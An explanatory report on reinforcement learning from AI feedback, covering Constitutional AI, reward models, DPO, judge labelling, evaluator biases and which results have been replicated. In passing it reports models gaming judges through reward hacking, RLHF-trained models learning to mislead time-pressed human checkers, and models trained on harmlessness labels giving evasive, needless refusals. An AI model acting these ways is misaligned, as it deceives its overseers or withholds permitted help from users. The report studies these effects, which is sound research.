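# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: how it scales and which of its gains replicate

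## What is reinforcement learning from AI feedback?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on judgements made by another language model or by the model itself. It is adapted from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT and most later assistants. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. RLAIF follows the same procedure, except that a language model compares the answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that assesses its answers is called the judge (papers also call it a labeler, a critic or a verifier).

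The term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) comes from *Constitutional AI* by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), an Anthropic paper in which a model compared answers for harmfulness using a short list of written principles, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers directly compared AI and human labels in work published as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024). Many readers took RLAIF and Constitutional AI for synonyms because Anthropic introduced both terms at once. *Beyond human data*, an early newsletter post from Interconnects, explained that RLAIF is the general method and Constitutional AI is one use of it.

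Developers wanted AI feedback mainly because human labelling is slow and expensive. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI-labelled comparison cost about $0.06 at 2023 GPT-4 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human-labelled one. The gap has since widened. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label at under a cent. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, since people may not be able to check everything a very capable model does. Their other aims were training goals that anyone could read, an assistant that explained its refusals instead of dodging the question, and the freedom to change the objective without collecting new human labels.

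The saving comes with a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias repeats across them, and training can magnify it, as the mathematics below shows.

### From example answers to a reward model

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then usually put it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they collect prompts with good example answers and adjust the model's weights until those answers become more probable. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its token number $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

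$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The negative log-likelihood of an example is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it, with the sign reversed.

SFT teaches by imitation, so it needs someone to write the answers. For qualities such as tone, tact or safety, there is often no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs. They sample two answers to the same prompt, usually from the SFT model, and a rater picks the better one. The preferred answer is called $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other $y_l$.

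A reward model turns many such pairs into a score for any single answer. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, researchers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

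The chance that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on how far its score lies above the second. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model means choosing its weights so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. Since only differences enter, adding 10 to the score of every answer changes nothing. A reward of 4.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and two reward models' raw scores do not lie on a common scale.

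### Optimising the policy

In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known algorithm for this; Lee and colleagues used a simpler one, REINFORCE. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

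The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model the policy started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance by averaging, over the policy's answers, the log ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as probable incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23 points of reward.

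*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. Without it, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, and a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. A policy that moves far from those answers may find text that scores well but reads badly. This is reward hacking, a rise in the training reward without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. The form of the penalty varies across papers. Lee and colleagues multiply the reward by $1-\beta$ and set $\beta$ to 0.05, which corresponds to about 0.053 in the formula above, so values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable between papers that use different formulas.

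This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a judge's bias gives one style of answer an undeserved half point. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy raises the odds of that style by a factor of 1.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal policy, but they move in its direction.

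Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. They solved the equation for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. There the extra term cancels, because both answers share a prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). With $h(y)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, it is

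$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss compares how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began with the same change for the rejected answer, and training widens the difference. The policy's own probabilities replace the reward model. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the loss on every pair is initially $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its weights.

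Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much easier to run than reinforcement learning because it needs neither a reward model nor new answers generated during training. It is not strictly reinforcement learning, but this report includes its results because researchers often use it on AI-labelled pairs and to test the same claims.

### How a judge's output becomes a label

Everything so far applies equally to human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues describe the switch to AI labels as replacing a human's probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ with an AI's. Whether the method works depends on how closely the two probabilities match, and on how the mismatch affects the results once training optimises against it.

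Lee and colleagues describe the labelling step in enough detail to follow. The judge is an ordinary general-purpose model with no special training for the job. Its prompt opens with instructions, which for summaries can be as short as telling the model that it is an expert rater and should output 1 or 2. A few solved examples may follow. Then come the source text and the two candidate summaries, and the prompt breaks off at the words "Preferred Summary=". The judge does not need to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one (the softmax function):

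$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}.$$

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.48, "2" a probability of 0.12, and other tokens the rest, then $p_1$ is 0.80.

The judge's answer also depends on which candidate comes first. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, the largest version of their judge, Google's PaLM 2, chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. To correct for this, they query the judge twice, once in each order, and average the results.

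If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A is shown first and 0.60 when A is shown second, the label is the average, 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. Averaging keeps position from deciding the label, though it doesn't improve a poor judge. A judge that gave 0.90 to whichever answer came first would produce $(0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50$, which carries no information about which answer is better, while a single query would have produced a confident label based only on position.

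A label of 0.70 is a soft label; a hard label would simply record that A won. To train a reward model on soft labels one replaces the earlier loss with a weighted version (the cross-entropy), in which $p$ is the label and $\Delta$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B:

$$L = -\big[\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big].$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores A half a point above B. Then $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss is $-(0.70 \ln 0.622 + 0.30 \ln 0.378)$, or about 0.62. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the gap is 0.85 and the reward model's own probability for A is exactly 0.70. It rises if the gap widens further, so the soft label limits how far training separates the two scores. With a hard label, the loss at a gap of 0.5 would be 0.47, and it would keep falling as the gap widened.

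Bai and colleagues used nearly the same procedure, but labeled the options (A) and (B) instead of 1 and 2 and drew a principle at random for each comparison. Soft labels gave them much better results than hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time.

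That property suffers when the judge reasons before it answers. Letting a judge write out its thinking (chain-of-thought prompting) often brings its choices closer to human ones. Lee and colleagues append the written reasoning to the prompt and read the token probabilities as before. But the judge usually picks a winner in its reasoning, which pushes those probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, so a verdict of 0.99 became 0.60. Without clamping, their policies drifted towards more extreme responses. The problem is, if anything, more pressing now, since Lambert notes that judges commonly explain their reasoning and then state a choice, with no token probabilities involved. That gives a hard label unless someone samples the judge several times.

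### Scores without a reward model

A reward model learns from answers that the policy produced before reinforcement learning began. As training continues, the policy's new answers resemble those less, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Training a new reward model periodically can help, but it takes time. Their alternative is direct scoring (d-RLAIF), in which the judge scores each answer as the policy produces it.

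The judge's prompt asks for a mark from 1 to 10. The researchers again read the probabilities instead of the text, this time over the ten possible marks, and compute a weighted average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i \mid x, y).$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a mark of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 5, the score is $3.5 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 6.9$. A final step rescales the score to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 6.9 becomes $2 \times (6.9-1)/9 - 1$, or about 0.31. Because the score uses the whole distribution, two answers whose most likely mark is 7 can still receive different rewards. Running the judge on every answer throughout training adds computing time, so Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the judge in these experiments.

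A single mark for overall quality leaves the judge to decide what quality is. A rubric reward instead scores an answer against a list of criteria, often written for the specific prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer. A judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the weighted share met, $r = \sum_j w_j c_j / \sum_j w_j$. Suppose a medical question has three criteria: an essential one with weight 1.0, an important one with weight 0.7 and an optional one with weight 0.3. An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria scores $1.3/2.0 = 0.65$. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) credit the answer with the weight's absolute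 value when the fault is absent. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire list and asking for one mark from 1 to 10, which makes the method close to direct scoring. The principles in Constitutional AI fit the same scheme. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe a constitution as a set of criteria fixed before the prompt is seen, and a prompt-specific rubric as the same kind of object adapted to one input.

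### Four things to scale, and two ways to replicate

Claims that AI feedback "scales" can refer to increasing the size of the judge, the size of the policy, the number of labels or the length of training. An experiment that varies one of these is weak evidence about the other three.

Within one family of models, a judge's size is a fair guide to the accuracy of its labels, but across families it can be badly misleading. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of size within a family by labelling the same kind of summary pairs with three sizes of PaLM 2. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with a panel of three frontier models on whether answers met the criteria of medical rubrics. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel 90.4% of the time, while the nominally larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed 61.9% of the time.

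Policy size may have a separate effect, because a bigger policy may learn more from the same feedback or be better at finding flaws in it. Isolating that effect requires using the same judge throughout, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they repeated a training run with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (a network's adjustable weights).

The low cost of AI labels helps most directly by letting developers collect more of them. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. More labels reduce noise but don't correct a bias that all of them share.

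Training length is the number of updates the policy receives, or the number of answers it samples, with a given source of reward. Longer training usually moves the policy further from the reference model, so one would expect reward hacking to appear in longer runs. Bai and colleagues tracked helpfulness and harmlessness during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated the policy every 25 steps, so readers can see whether quality rises with reward.

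These quantities can easily change together. With a reward model, the judge labels the data before reinforcement learning starts, so a larger judge adds compute only at that stage, and a developer can lengthen training without new labels. Under direct scoring, every additional step needs new judgements, so the number of labels grows with training length. Enlarging the judge while keeping the policy small also widens the gap in ability between the two. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour into another, so some of the gain from a large judge may be what any small model would get from a strong teacher.

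Replication can also be direct or conceptual. In a direct replication, other researchers use the same models, data and settings to see whether they get the same result. In a conceptual replication, they test the same claim with different models, data or methods. If a direct replication fails, the original result may have been luck or may have depended on an unreported detail. If a conceptual replication fails, the original result may still hold for the models it tested but not extend to others. A successful conceptual replication is more useful than a successful direct one to someone who wants to apply the method elsewhere, but it cannot confirm the size of the original effect.

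Direct replication is rare in this field. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released their principles and prompts but not the models they trained. Google sold access to PaLM 2, but Lee and colleagues warned that exact reproduction was not guaranteed because the models behind the service could change.

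## How are helpfulness, harmlessness and self-improvement measured?

Whether a replication succeeds depends on what the two experiments measured, and papers on AI feedback use at least six measures that are not interchangeable. Some rely on people to assess the results, and others rely on a language model. In this report, an evaluator is a model that assesses finished policies and a judge is a model that supplies the training signal, though sometimes one model does both.

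### Win rate and Elo

The most direct measure is the human win rate, which is how often raters prefer one policy's answer to another's. Lee and colleagues showed raters a prompt with answers from several policies and asked them to rank the answers without ties, which gave a winner for every pair of policies. Three people rated each of about 2,000 such sets. The win rate ignores how large the preference is, so a policy scores 100% if it is barely better on every prompt but 50% if it is far better on half the prompts and barely worse on the rest. Because raters can't declare a tie, a trivial difference, such as length, can decide between two nearly identical answers.

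A win rate belongs to one pair of policies. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many policies on one scale:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means a win rate of about 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 means 91%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, with 100 points equal to a reward difference of 0.58, so again only differences in ratings matter. The formula assumes a single number can describe each policy, so no set of ratings fits if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

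Bai and colleagues computed their Elo scores from 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 model snapshots. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot would appear in about 680 harmlessness comparisons, so gaps of ten or twenty Elo points are probably noise.

### What counts as harmless

Ranking works badly when most answers are safe, so Lee and colleagues had raters judge each answer in the harmless-dialogue task separately. The harmless rate is the share of answers they marked harmless. This rate means little without a measure of helpfulness because, as Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

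The instructions to raters matter as much as the choice of measure. In earlier work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues asked raters only to choose the more harmless answer. Raters rewarded evasive refusals, and models trained on their labels learned to give canned replies such as "I can't answer that". For the Constitutional AI tests, the researchers told raters to prefer the more open and thoughtful of two equally harmless answers.

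A made-up example shows how much such a rule can change the scores. Suppose two models answer 100 hostile prompts. One refuses them all curtly and is never harmful. The other explains its refusals but gives harmful answers to 20 prompts. If raters judge only harmlessness and split evenly on the 80 prompts where both models are safe, the curt model wins 60 comparisons and leads by 70 Elo points. If they prefer the explained refusal on those 80, the other model leads by 241 points.

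Bai and colleagues suspect that their new instruction lowered the scores of the model trained on human harmlessness labels and raised those of a model trained only to be helpful. The human-feedback baseline was in effect trained under one definition of harmlessness and tested under another. The pool of workers had also changed. All the Elo scores in the paper come from tests under the new instruction, so they cannot show how much of the AI-feedback model's lead depends on it. The new definition is arguably closer to what users want, but it mixes some helpfulness into harmlessness.

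The same paper also measures harmfulness without comparisons. Workers had tried to bait a model into saying something harmful and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict those ratings and applied it to 256 answers for each of 64 prompts. The resulting score predicts how a person would have rated their own attack, on a fairly narrow set of prompts.

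Attack success rate is the share of prompts designed to draw out harmful content that succeed. It depends on which attacks are used, who decides what counts as success, and how many attempts are allowed. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 40%. A model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score of zero on this measure too.

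### Judge agreement

Researchers often check a judge before any training takes place, by comparing its choices with human ones on $D$ preference pairs:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\text{AI}} = y_i^{\text{human}}\big].$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when the judge gives the higher probability to the answer the human chose, and 0 otherwise, so giving that answer 51% counts the same as giving it 99%. Guessing scores 50%, and the realistic maximum is well below 100% because people disagree with each other. The best judge that Lee and colleagues tested scored 78.0% on summaries, which they compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people on that dataset. The comparison probably favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident.

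Agreement rates also don't show whether a judge's mistakes are random or biased. Two judges can each match people on 80% of pairs, but if one errs at random and the other errs by picking the longer answer, only the second will teach the policy to write long answers. Lee and colleagues compared two reward models, and the one that agreed with people less often produced the better policy. It was trained on labels from a detailed prompt with written reasoning and matched 74.2% of held-out human choices, while the other was trained on labels from a plain prompt and matched 77.9%.

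### Correcting for length

Raters tend to favour longer answers, and reinforcement learning often makes answers longer. In the summarisation experiment by Lee and colleagues, summaries averaged 164 characters after training on AI feedback, 161 after human feedback and 132 for the SFT model. The researchers estimated what raters would have chosen at equal length:

1. For each comparison, divide the length of A's answer by the length of B's. Call this ratio $\rho$.
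2. Record whether the rater preferred A.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which means choosing $a$ and $b$ so that $P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\rho)$ matches the recorded choices as closely as possible.
4. Set $\rho = 1$. The result, $\sigma(a+b)$, is the length-adjusted win rate.

If the fit gives $a = -1.6$ and $b = 2$, the predicted win rate is 71% at a ratio of 1.24 (164 divided by 132) and 60% at a ratio of 1. The actual correction for summaries was similar, from 71% to 59%.

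The method assumes that the regression has learned the real effect of length on preference, and Lee and colleagues call it imperfect for that reason. A longer summary may be better because it contains more, in which case the adjustment removes a real gain along with the bias. If one policy nearly always writes more, there are also few comparisons near a length ratio of 1, and the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve. Lee and colleagues suggest that training all policies to write answers of similar length would be more principled. The correction can matter a great deal. After they applied it to another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither AI feedback nor human feedback showed a meaningful gain over the SFT model.

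### Language models as evaluators

Human ratings are slow to collect, so many papers rely on benchmarks in which a language model rates the answers. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a policy's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 typically scores each answer from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions, and its judge compares answers in pairs.

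Models could easily raise their early AlpacaEval scores by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference-training methods, describes in detail. A logistic regression predicts the evaluator's choice from the question, the model and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction across questions when that difference is set to zero. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

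A benchmark can have a correlation of 0.98 across a leaderboard that includes both weak and strong models and still be unable to separate two good ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between adjacent models in a snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten. An evaluator bias of a few points could reorder most of that list.

By 2025 and 2026, rubrics had become a popular alternative. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Rubrics remove the effect of answer order because the evaluator sees one answer at a time, but they do not remove favouritism.

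### Measured biases of evaluators

The bias that matters most for AI feedback arises when the evaluator is related to a model that supplied training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned ones against one another.

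Their leakage score measures how far the win rate that an evaluator gives its own student exceeds the average win rate that the two evaluators in a pair give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. For students built on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama. When the students learned from the evaluators' preferences through DPO instead of imitating their answers, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 5.2%. Training on AI preferences therefore seems to cause much less leakage than imitating AI answers, though this comparison covers only one pair of evaluators.

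Style accounts for a good part of the effect. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style while keeping the content, and the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered the score almost as much.

Evaluators may also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often evaluators marked criteria as met when the answer had failed them. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether a criterion is met, GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often with its own answers as with those of unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it 1.8 times as often. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely makes the mistake at all, but the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three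 of four bands of difficulty. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama models did not strongly favour themselves. In a separate test on instruction following, a majority vote of five evaluators reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Researchers disagree about how much of this self-preference is favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge answers to it poorly, and may pick its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the evaluator's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The evaluators chose the replacement nearly as often as they had chosen their own. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference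 that earlier methods measured.

Raw scores from newer models are also hard to interpret. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared with controls in place.

Self-preference probably exists but is smaller and less general than early studies suggested. Roytburg and colleagues still found it in several larger models. For instance, the control reduced Qwen2.5-72B's measured preference for its own answers from 54% to 20% on mathematics problems it had got wrong. Pombal and colleagues had already compared each evaluator's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards others, so the same objection applies less strongly to their result.

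Evaluators also favour answers from their own model family, even under similar checks. Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the evaluator. Answers from the Yi family, for example, received 49.7% support from a Yi evaluator and 42.1% on average from the other three families. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The evaluators were older open-weight models and not very reliable, since 55.4% of their verdicts flipped when the two answers changed places. The effect may well differ in size in stronger models.

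### Do evaluators reward what people respond to?

These studies all test whether evaluators treat some models unfairly, but an evaluator could be fair to every model and still favor the wrong qualities. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) compared AI preferences with user engagement on 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. It ranked each answer only against others to the same question, because vote counts depend heavily on how many people see the question.

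Four models predicted those rankings poorly. Their average rank correlations with the votes were −0.13 for ChatGPT, −0.08 for DeepSeek, about zero for Llama and 0.18 for Claude. When the researchers asked models to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, those with emotional appeal and memorable expression tended to get more votes, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes.

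However, votes are a doubtful measure of quality, because people may upvote an answer for being funny or appearing early. In the same study, 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched real ones and preferred the AI answers 60% of the time, even though they judged the real ones more human-like 93% of the time. The result shows a gap between two kinds of human response at least as clearly as one between people and models.

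### Human ratings are not ground truth

Raters disagree, tire and miss errors. Two graduate-level researchers in language processing labelled the same 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues and agreed on only 66.5% of them. A more serious worry is that training can exploit raters' errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens in ordinary RLHF. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to check each answer and 10 minutes to check each program. The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often.

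| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

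Researchers who later tried to build on the released code doubted that the set-up was ordinary. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, not the story. Under these conditions, a policy usually cannot find the right answer and can learn only to argue persuasively.

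Using the original code and the general reward model, they again found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly on the question task. They then switched to a model that could read the full story, gave the reward model the story as well, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose along with reward. When they kept the new model but restored the cuts to the text, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern did not return, so missing text does not fully explain it. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings.

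The original team replied that truncation is common in practice and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. Some human supervision is like this, but the paper had presented its pipeline as standard and mentioned neither choice. The measurements show that people under time pressure can become worse at spotting a model's errors after the model undergoes this training, but they are weak evidence that normal RLHF has this effect or that it would be this large.

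### One model as judge and evaluator

Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of an answer's real quality $q$ and the evaluator's bias in its favour $b$. Training against a judge raises $q + b$ for that judge. If the same judge then evaluates the policy, a gain of 2 points in quality and 5 in exploited bias appears as a gain of 7, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The measured gain would be about 2 with an evaluator whose biases are unrelated, and would probably fall between 2 and 7 with one from the same model family.

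The overlap can also be less visible. Lee and colleagues used human raters for their reported win rates, but they used a language model to help choose which checkpoint of each policy the raters saw. The language model compared four candidate checkpoints with the SFT model, and the researchers then inspected about a dozen examples themselves.

Claims of self-improvement need the most care because the judge is deliberately as closely related to the policy as possible. In strict self-improvement, the judge is the same checkpoint as the policy before training. Lee and colleagues' helpful-dialogue experiment with direct scoring meets this definition. Their summarisation experiment with a judge of the same size does not, because the policy had been fine-tuned on summaries and the judge had not.

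Showing self-improvement takes more than using the same checkpoint as policy and judge. No stronger model should write example answers, rubrics or reference solutions for the training data, because the policy may then be learning from that model. The evaluator should be people, an unrelated model or an automatic check. It should assess the policy before and after training on new prompts, with the same sampling settings and some control for length. Repeating the training with the same prompts and number of updates, but with randomly shuffled preference labels, would show how much of the gain comes from the model's judgements and how much from further training of any kind.

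## Does AI feedback make dialogue models more harmless, and who has reproduced it?

The best-known evidence that AI feedback makes a dialogue model less harmful comes from Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI experiment. Bai and colleagues started with a 52-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be helpful, so it also complied with many harmful requests. The model first rewrote its own harmful answers, and a fresh model learned to imitate the rewritten versions. An AI judge then compared pairs of the new model's answers, and the researchers used its preferences for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

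### Critique and revision

The rewriting stage used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them in earlier work, and a language model wrote another 140,335 in the same style. The helpful model answered each prompt, then was told to point out what was harmful in its answer, and then was told to rewrite it. In one example, someone asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then writes that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises its answer to advise against the idea.

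Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. Each principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision, and different principles emphasise different kinds of harm. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. In an example about shoplifting, the model wrote in its fourth critique that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children.

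The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. So the researchers tried asking for revisions without critiques. Small models did worse this way, but large ones did about as well, so the instruction to rewrite may be enough for a large model. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Adding more principles did not raise harmlessness scores, but the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied, which helps reinforcement learning later.

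All of these scores came from a reward model trained on human preferences, so they are only a proxy for human judgments. The harmlessness score rose with each round of revision, and a separate helpfulness score fell.

To limit that loss, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 731,000 revisions from all four rounds, mixed with about 271,000 of the helpful model's ordinary answers to harmless requests.

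### Where the human labels remained

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The judge was normally a plain pretrained model, but the researchers used the helpful model when they wanted the judge to reason in writing before choosing, because the helpful model reasoned better.

People contributed more than the phrase "AI feedback" suggests. The reward model learned harmlessness from AI comparisons but helpfulness from human ones. The model that wrote and revised the answers had been trained with human feedback, and people had written the principles and the worked examples in the prompts. The experiment therefore tested whether AI labels can replace human labels for harmlessness while people still supply the labels for helpfulness.

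The human helpfulness labels also penalise a policy that refuses everything. Anthropic later ran the experiment without them and got poor results.

### What the raters preferred

Crowdworkers conversed with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues plotted the resulting Elo scores but did not tabulate them, so this paragraph reports only the ranking. The constitutional model that had gone through both training stages was the most harmless, followed by the model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the model trained only on revisions, and the helpful-only model. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than the ones trained on human feedback. Having the judge write out its reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

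Revisions alone did not match human feedback. The policy overtook it only after reinforcement learning on AI comparisons, so a replication that leaves the comparisons out may not show the same gain. The researchers also plotted scores for smaller models but don't say at what size the advantage appears.

The lead over human feedback is hard to interpret, partly because raters were told to prefer open answers over evasive ones, which counted against the human-feedback model. That model became steadily less harmful during training on the predicted harmfulness score, which has no such preference built in. The constitutional models did too, and only the helpful-only model got worse. In the Elo tests, however, the human-feedback model's harmlessness declined late in training, and the researchers suspect that growing evasiveness was the reason. Both kinds of feedback seem to have reduced harmful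 content. The clearest advantage of AI feedback was that the constitutional model was almost never evasive when it declined requests.

Another difference is that the constitutional runs began reinforcement learning from the revision-trained model, while the human-feedback runs began from a plain pretrained model. Some of the gap may therefore come from the revisions. A cleaner test would start both policies from the same checkpoint and change only the source of the harmlessness labels.

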